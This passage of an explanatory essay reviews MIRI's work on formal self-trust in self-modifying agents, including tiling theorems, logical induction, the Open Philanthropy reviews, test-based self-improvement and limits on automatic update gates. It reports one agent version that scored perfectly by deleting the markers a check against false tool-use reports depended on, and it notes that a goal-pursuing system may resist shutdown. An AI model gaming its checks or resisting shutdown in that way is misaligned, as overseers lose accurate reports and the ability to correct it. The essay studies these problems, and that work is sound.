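The fourth theorem, an earlier variant, requires faith only in single choices, but it also assumes that learning what happens at one decision never changes which action is best at another. This assumption excludes the button case whatever the agent believes, because the best action at one decision is to choose the same button, green or red, as at the other. The third theorem excludes the case only if the agent expects to coordinate badly.

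### How much the assumptions carry

Some fairness assumption is needed, because an environment could punish agents for leaving themselves unmodified. But the assumption also excludes realistic cases. Critch's bounded FairBot cooperates only if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will. So it may cooperate with a simple program but defect against an obscure one that behaves the same way, which gives the obscure program a reason to rewrite itself.

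The third proof depends mainly on an assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax. The agent need not know which action it will choose, but it must expect a result at least as good as if it did. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call the assumption almost a violation of the Vingean principle. An agent with little time to think might reasonably doubt that its later calculation will find the best action. The theorem also uses expectations about expectations, so the agent must assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. The 2013 reflection principle might make this consistent, but nobody can compute the probabilities it provides.

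The conclusion also rules out only a strict preference for a modification, so an agent could be indifferent to a modification and still choose it. Because the theorems use the agent's own expectations, an agent with badly mistaken beliefs could satisfy the theorems and keep those beliefs.

### Agents with limited time to think

Demski and colleagues turn to logical induction to replace unlimited reasoning with something more realistic. UDT relies on the agent's prior, but an inductor's early prices can be almost anything because it has had no time to compute. Demski and Martín Soto worked out a version of UDT for inductors in 2023, but it was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem.

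Demski and colleagues would like an agent to act as if it had updated on the results of its own thinking unless it has a reason not to. A poor prior would then do less harm. A variant of the coin problem illustrates this, in which practice flips correspond to those results. The coin has an unknown bias, and the predictor first shows the agent some practice flips. If after tails the predictor considers only what the agent would have done after seeing these same flips, a UDT 1.1 agent estimates the bias from them and pays unless the chance of heads is above 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, the agent ignores them and pays.

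That requires a definition of what an agent observes when it thinks. One candidate is its complete list of prices, but a sentence stating the whole list is longer than any sentence on it. Eisenstat's *Bayesian logical induction* assigns probabilities to such long sentences, so that each day's change in prices counts as an ordinary update on the new list. But an inductor can meet Eisenstat's conditions by assigning probability 1 to its prices never changing. Every actual change is then an event to which it had assigned probability 0. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions will give a good tiling theorem for UDT 1.0.

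In a comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski reports losing interest in proofs that every action is safe, because probabilistic results seem strong enough and the solutions they need look less suspicious. Demski still expects something like Löb's theorem to matter for cooperation, but hopes to use *Payor's lemma* instead: if a theory proves □(□φ → φ) → φ, then it proves φ. The lemma's proof uses only D1 and D2, so it avoids the condition that caused trouble for probabilities.

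Demski has since given decision theory a lower priority and now studies when one logical inductor, representing the progress of human science and philosophy, should trust another, representing the progress of AI. The self-trust theorem does not answer this question, because it concerns the later prices of a single inductor. The trading criterion answers it in part. Traders in the first market can profit by following the second inductor until the first market's prices catch up, provided that they can read the second inductor's prices efficiently, that it is consistently more accurate, and that the theorem prover soon settles the sentences in question. If nothing ever settles the sentences, this argument gives the first inductor no reason to defer.

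According to *What comes with cheap math*, Anson Berns and a collaborator have been developing a model of trust between inductors and asking Claude to verify everything in Lean. The collaborator had read the informal proofs but not yet the theorem statements in Lean. Lean checks that the statements are proved as written, so someone still has to confirm that they express the intended claims about trust.

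## Is the search for formal self-trust worth pursuing for AI safety?

The designs that try to get around the Löbian obstacle are for agents that nobody plans to build. Writing as MIRI's executive director, Soares (2016) said in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that practical advanced AI will almost certainly not be logic-based. The case for the research therefore depends on whether studying logic-based agents teaches something useful about other kinds.

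### Compounding errors and clearer concepts

One argument for the search is that small errors compound. Suppose a system rewrites itself 1,000 times, and each rewrite independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of corrupting its goals. The chance that at least one rewrite corrupts them is 63 per cent. Keeping the total risk below 1 per cent over a million rewrites requires a risk of about one in 100 million per rewrite. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is this low would take about 300 million tests without a failure, whereas a proof covers every case.

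The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that nobody notices or repairs them. It also makes proofs look safer than they are. A proof about a system's behaviour relies on a description of the world, and a mistake in that description could affect every rewrite.

Soares gave more weight to what can be learned from idealised models. An AI system that reasons about programs, including itself, has to deal with facts it has no time to work out. Logic is mathematicians' main tool for expressing claims like "this program outputs 7", so MIRI used it as the simplest setting for studying such reasoning. Real systems will rely on heuristics, but Soares argued that if a method doesn't work, a heuristic that approximates it probably won't either. The procrastination paradox supports this, since it does not depend on formal proof.

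In comments that Soares appended, Yudkowsky described progress in AI safety as mainly progress in conceptual clarity. One example is *utility indifference*, the idea of adjusting a system's goals so that it loses nothing by being shut down. Without this adjustment, a system that pursues a goal may have a reason to stop people from turning it off. Stuart Armstrong's original proposal failed completely, but Yudkowsky still counted it as progress because people who know why it failed will not make the same mistake.

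The work on successors is part of a wider agenda that *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein) calls "highly reliable agent designs". The agenda also covers decision theory, world-models and logical uncertainty. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) found that people defend it for four different reasons.

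| Argument | What the research would provide | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| incidental utility | some knowledge of how AI systems could fail | it may also help people build more powerful AI |
| deconfusion | clearer concepts of agency and reasoning | other research clarifies concepts too, and an inexact theory may not help with real systems |
| precise specification | a theory exact enough to build at least one AI system that people understand | good reasoning may be too messy for such a theory |
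| prediction | a theory that predicts any AI system, however people built it | the same |

Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for prediction, although critics seemed to attribute that aim to MIRI. The results on self-trust fit deconfusion best. They identify forms of trust that lead to contradiction or endless delay, but have not produced a usable design.

### The Open Philanthropy reviews

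In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of five results that MIRI had chosen as particularly noteworthy. It recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student, and also used four of its own advisers: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the reviews of the three finished papers.

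Fallenstein and Kumar's HOL4 paper made the best impression. The outside reviewer called it "an important milestone" and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. But the paper contained no case study of a self-updating program, and it seemed to lack a proof checker that could run inside HOL, which such a program would need. Soares agreed, and reported that the follow-up project was going slowly because HOL itself needed work.

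Two of Open Philanthropy's advisers reviewed the same paper and doubted its relevance to safety. One thought the obstacle would probably not arise for systems that reason with probabilities and judge their own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use. This adviser expected developers to train AI systems to reason well and to find out by experience how reliable they are. Still, the adviser thought anyone who considered the question easy to settle had probably not engaged with MIRI's argument.

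The other adviser suggested easier solutions even for agents that do act on proofs. Designers could add enough reflection axioms for any fixed number of successors, or let the agent rewrite only certain components. Soares replied that MIRI had tried a modular approach and found that it didn't help. He said a fixed number of successors would help "in a sense", but MIRI was treating the obstacle as a symptom of a gap in the theory of reasoning, which it wanted to understand. The adviser's suggestion of a fixed number is sound engineering advice, since a large enough number would cover every successor a real machine would have, but it doesn't explain why self-trust fails.

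The second paper, *Inductive Coherence*, was a forerunner of logical induction. One adviser pointed out that its guarantees concern only what a system eventually believes. A system could meet them and still be certain of something unproved when it has to act, as long as it would correct itself later. A system that misses patterns can also be safe if it is appropriately uncertain. Much of this criticism carries over to logical induction. An outside reviewer also objected that the algorithm takes doubly exponential time. Soares answered that existing theories of ideal induction are not computable at all, so even this was progress.

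The third paper was about learning to make predictions when the outcomes arrive late. One reviewer found gaps in its main proof, which MIRI then filled. Another thought the paper added very little to what was known.

Open Philanthropy's advisers compared the five results to one to three years' work by an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student. They agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years that it had considered. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. If MIRI was right, their verdict is weak evidence about its progress, and funders have little other evidence to use.

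A year later Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a leading machine-learning researcher, although the advisers' opinions, on balance, still left Open Philanthropy sceptical.

Soares traced the dispute to two questions: how hard it is to make AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research can change which kind of AI comes first. The first question is still open. Events have gone against MIRI on the second, since ten years later the most capable systems come from deep learning and no theory of self-trust has changed how developers build them.

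### Dewey's assessment

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. In 2017 Dewey estimated a 20 per cent chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help people build safe AI if little other safety research existed, and about a 10 per cent chance after allowing for other research. Dewey thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve.

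Rice and Manheim report that Dewey's main objection was the lack of precedents. The closest existing work was Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction, and AIXI, a model of an ideal agent built on it. Neither seemed to have been applicable to real AI systems. Dewey also suspected that such theories would take too many resources to apply.

Soares replied that useful basic theory looks more like the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, which gave engineers ways to analyse systems they designed by other means. He also compared early mistakes in AI design to the way the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, a choice from the early 1970s that still causes security flaws. MIRI expected a better understanding of reasoning to help with many failures at once, and did not expect each open problem to correspond to one particular failure.

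The examples show that basic theory can prove useful, but they are famous because it did, so they are weak evidence of how often it does. Despite the 10 per cent estimate, Dewey favoured supporting enough of the research to find out whether that figure was too low, because few others would fund it.

### Replacing proof with tests

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) requires a proof before each rewrite, but such proofs are infeasible for most changes to a real program. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that tests each new version instead. The system keeps an archive of coding agents. It repeatedly picks one, has it modify its own code with the help of a language model, and runs the result on programming tasks. It adds working versions to the archive, including those that score worse than their parents, because a later improvement may build on them.

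The best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists several related systems, including the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. This rating method addresses empirically a version of the question that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent had to settle by proof.

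The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise here because the agents don't have to prove that the tests are reliable. People decide that in advance, and the agents cannot rewrite the language model, the benchmarks or the procedure that manages the archive. A fixed outer layer is the most practical alternative to formal self-trust, but it works only if the layer is sound. In one experiment, researchers asked the system to stop its agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the check relied on.

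### What an automatic gate can guarantee

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies the limits of such checks. It calls a procedure that accepts or rejects updates a *gate*. Let a program score 1 if it outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 if it outputs anything else or never stops. Suppose the current program scores 0, and some gate always reaches a verdict and accepts exactly the improvements.

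1. Write a program q that runs the gate on q itself. If the gate accepts q, q outputs 0. If the gate rejects q, q outputs 1.
2. If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0, so the gate has accepted something that is not an improvement.
3. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement.

So no such gate exists. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, by which no algorithm decides any non-trivial property of what programs compute. They extend the argument to a procedure that only has to find *some* improvement in a list of proposals, if the list contains one. A random gate that errs at most a third of the time is also impossible, because an ordinary program could simulate every sequence of its coin tosses and take the majority verdict, which would make that program the gate already ruled out.

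If its proof system is sound, a gate that accepts only updates proven to be improvements never accepts a bad one. But it also rejects infinitely many real improvements. Proving that program q is better than program p requires proving that p never outputs 1, and no sound formal system proves every true sentence of this kind.

These results rule out a perfect gate, but developers don't need one. They can accept missing some improvements if the gate finds enough others. The proof-based gate avoids the Löbian obstacle only because the gate itself stays fixed.

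With a time limit and a finite list of proposals, a program can simply run every candidate and pick one that scores better. The trick with q then fails, because running the gate would take q past the time limit. But the result is only as good as the limited test. Moser and colleagues give an example in which each update makes one more answer fast and one more answer wrong. With ten tasks, the scores are:

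| Updates accepted | Correct within the time limit | Correct if given enough time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts every update because it checks only the middle column. This problem matters more in practice than the impossibility theorems, since it involves no self-reference and nobody trying to fool the gate. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically repeating the tests with a larger limit, which would reveal the loss. They also note that their theorems do not apply to gates that use human input. A theory of formal self-trust does not answer the urgent question for loops that run on tests, which is whether the tests measure the right thing.

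### MIRI's change of course

MIRI made technical research its main activity in 2013 and added a machine-learning agenda in 2016. MIRI (2024) wrote in its end-of-year update that it had scaled back its ambitions for alignment research while rethinking its strategy in 2021–22. In June 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time. MIRI turned to governance research and to informing policymakers and the public. It now argues for shutting down frontier AI development.

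Demski lost a job because of this decision but continued the research program. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), Demski explained that the purpose of studying tiling was to learn when AI systems will preserve safety properties as they modify themselves, and when people can justifiably trust AI systems. Demski also thought that secrecy at MIRI had slowed the work by cutting it off from feedback, and planned to work more openly.

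According to *Understanding Trust Project Update*, Demski took on four mentees in spring 2025, two of whom co-authored the paper with the tiling theorems. The project's weekly meetings have continued, and Demski also offers mentoring through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS's *Abram Demski* describes a proof of absolute safety from no assumptions as impossible, and calls instead for arguments that state their assumptions and connect them rigorously.

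### How close is the parallel with Hilbert?

Defenders of MIRI's research appeal to the history of mathematics. As Rice and Manheim summarise the argument, people were once thoroughly confused about infinity but learned to reason about it coherently, and the same could happen with agency. Sceptics about controlling advanced AI have cited Hilbert's confidence before Gödel's theorems as a warning. Neither side develops the parallel in detail, so the comparison below is an inference from the two histories.

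Hilbert's program and the search for formal self-trust both sought a guarantee that covers proofs nobody has seen yet. But Hilbert wanted to justify strong theories by weaker means, while a parent agent has to justify a successor at least as strong as itself. Consistency is also a precise question once the axioms and rules are fixed, whereas a successor's safety depends on a physical world that the agent can describe only approximately. Even a complete solution to the Löbian obstacle would therefore leave much of the risk in place. Demski's present aim is closer to Feferman's relativised versions of Hilbert's program, which reduce a theory to stated assumptions that someone already accepts.

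Mathematicians did not need Hilbert's guarantee. They kept using analysis without a finitary consistency proof, and when Russell found a contradiction in Frege's system, logicians could replace the axioms. AI developers also manage without formal self-trust, but their position is worse because their automatic checks already fail in practice and a serious failure in a powerful system might be impossible to undo. Some form of assurance is therefore more valuable for AI than it was for mathematics, though it need not be a proof.

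Hilbert's program led to proof theory and helped to prompt the definition of an algorithm. The work on self-trust has led to logical induction, the bounded version of Löb's theorem, programs that cooperate by proof, and the tiling theorems. These results are real, but few people outside a small community use them. The self-trust work is younger, though that explains only part of the difference, since Gödel's theorems were already in print by 1934, thirteen years after Hilbert's Hamburg talks. Hilbert's school also included some of the best mathematicians of the day, while MIRI had only about four publicly active researchers on agent foundations at a time. It would be a mistake to expect every failed program to be as fruitful as Hilbert's, which people remember partly for its results.

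The greatest difference from Hilbert's program is the time available. Hilbert had no deadline, and Simpson was still recovering parts of the program in 1988. MIRI disbanded its team because it expected advanced AI to arrive before the theory was ready. AI has since sped up mathematics, including the work on FairBot and on trust between inductors. But faster AI progress also means that developers must decide sooner how far to let their systems rewrite themselves, and someone still has to judge whether a theorem's assumptions hold for any of those systems.
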